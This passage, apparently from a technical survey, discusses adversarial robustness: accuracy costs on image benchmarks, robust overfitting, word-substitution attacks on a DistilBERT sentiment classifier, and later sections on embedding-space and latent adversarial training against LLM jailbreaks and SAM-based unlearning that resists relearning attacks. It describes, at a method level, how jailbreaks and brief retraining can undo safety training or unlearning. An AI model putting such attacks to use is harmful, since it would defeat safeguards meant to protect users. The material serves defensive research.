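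Robust models are still less accurate on clean images. On this part of the leaderboard, they averaged 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The gap was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where the attack limit was 4/255. These are rough estimates, because Bunzel had to compare about half of the models with a related design instead of the same one. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model reached 99.5%, about 6 points more than the most robust network.

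Larger networks and more training data improve robustness, but only up to a point. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fooled people. In the linear theory, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro defined consistent attacks to exclude such cases.

Robust overfitting, the gradual loss of robustness on new images described earlier, occurs even with a strong PGD attack. A more accurate inner maximisation therefore prevents catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with GradAlign for up to 200 epochs without a sudden collapse, but robustness on test images still declined slightly in runs longer than 30 epochs.

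Linear models are more useful for understanding robust overfitting than the sudden collapse, which cannot occur in them. In Clarysse and colleagues' model, even exact adversarial training generalised badly from a small sample. However, the linear theory doesn't reproduce the gradual decline seen in deep networks.

### Text and language models

An adversary can't change a word by a small ε, so attacks on text usually replace words while trying to preserve the meaning. Zhang and colleagues tested SAM against two such attacks, PSO and IGA, on DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. For adversarial training, they added attacked reviews to the training set.

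| Training | Clean accuracy | Success rate of PSO | Success rate of IGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.4% | 22.7% | 84.1% |
| SAM | 84.6% | 17.1% | 74.5% |
| Adversarial, with PSO examples | 83.8% | 16.9% | 86.8% |
| Adversarial, with IGA examples | 84.0% | 22.1% | 71.7% |

SAM reduced the success of both attacks without lowering clean accuracy. Each adversarially trained model did slightly better than SAM against the attack it had trained on and worse against the other. Adversarial training lowered the average success rate of both attacks relative to standard training. Zhang and colleagues say that it made the classifier more vulnerable overall, but their averages support this only in comparison with SAM. The test used a fixed collection of attacked reviews, whereas adversarial training on images generates new attacks as the weights change.

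For larger language models, a common solution is to attack the vectors inside the network. A model converts each word or part of a word into an embedding, a list of numbers that gradient methods can change by small amounts. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, trained models to refuse harmful requests despite changes to these embeddings. The models also became more resistant to attacks that used real text, and training took far less computation than searching for adversarial text at every step.

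Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) applied the changes deeper in the network in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* and found that this improved resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. These results support the general idea that robustness to small internal changes can protect against changes to the input. The exact guarantee of the linear case doesn't carry over, because an embedding attack may reach vectors that no text produces, and a text attack may move the embeddings further than the training allowed.

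SAM has a more direct use in unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model. Brief further training can often bring the removed knowledge back. An adversary who does this changes the model's weights, so SAM's objective describes this threat much better than it describes altered images. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) added SAM to existing unlearning methods and found that the removed knowledge became harder to restore and that the models resisted jailbreaks better.

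The protection has the same limitation as in a linear classifier. SAM covers only weight changes of length up to ρ, and later training can move the weights much further. A network that resists a short period of retraining may therefore not resist someone with more data or computing time.
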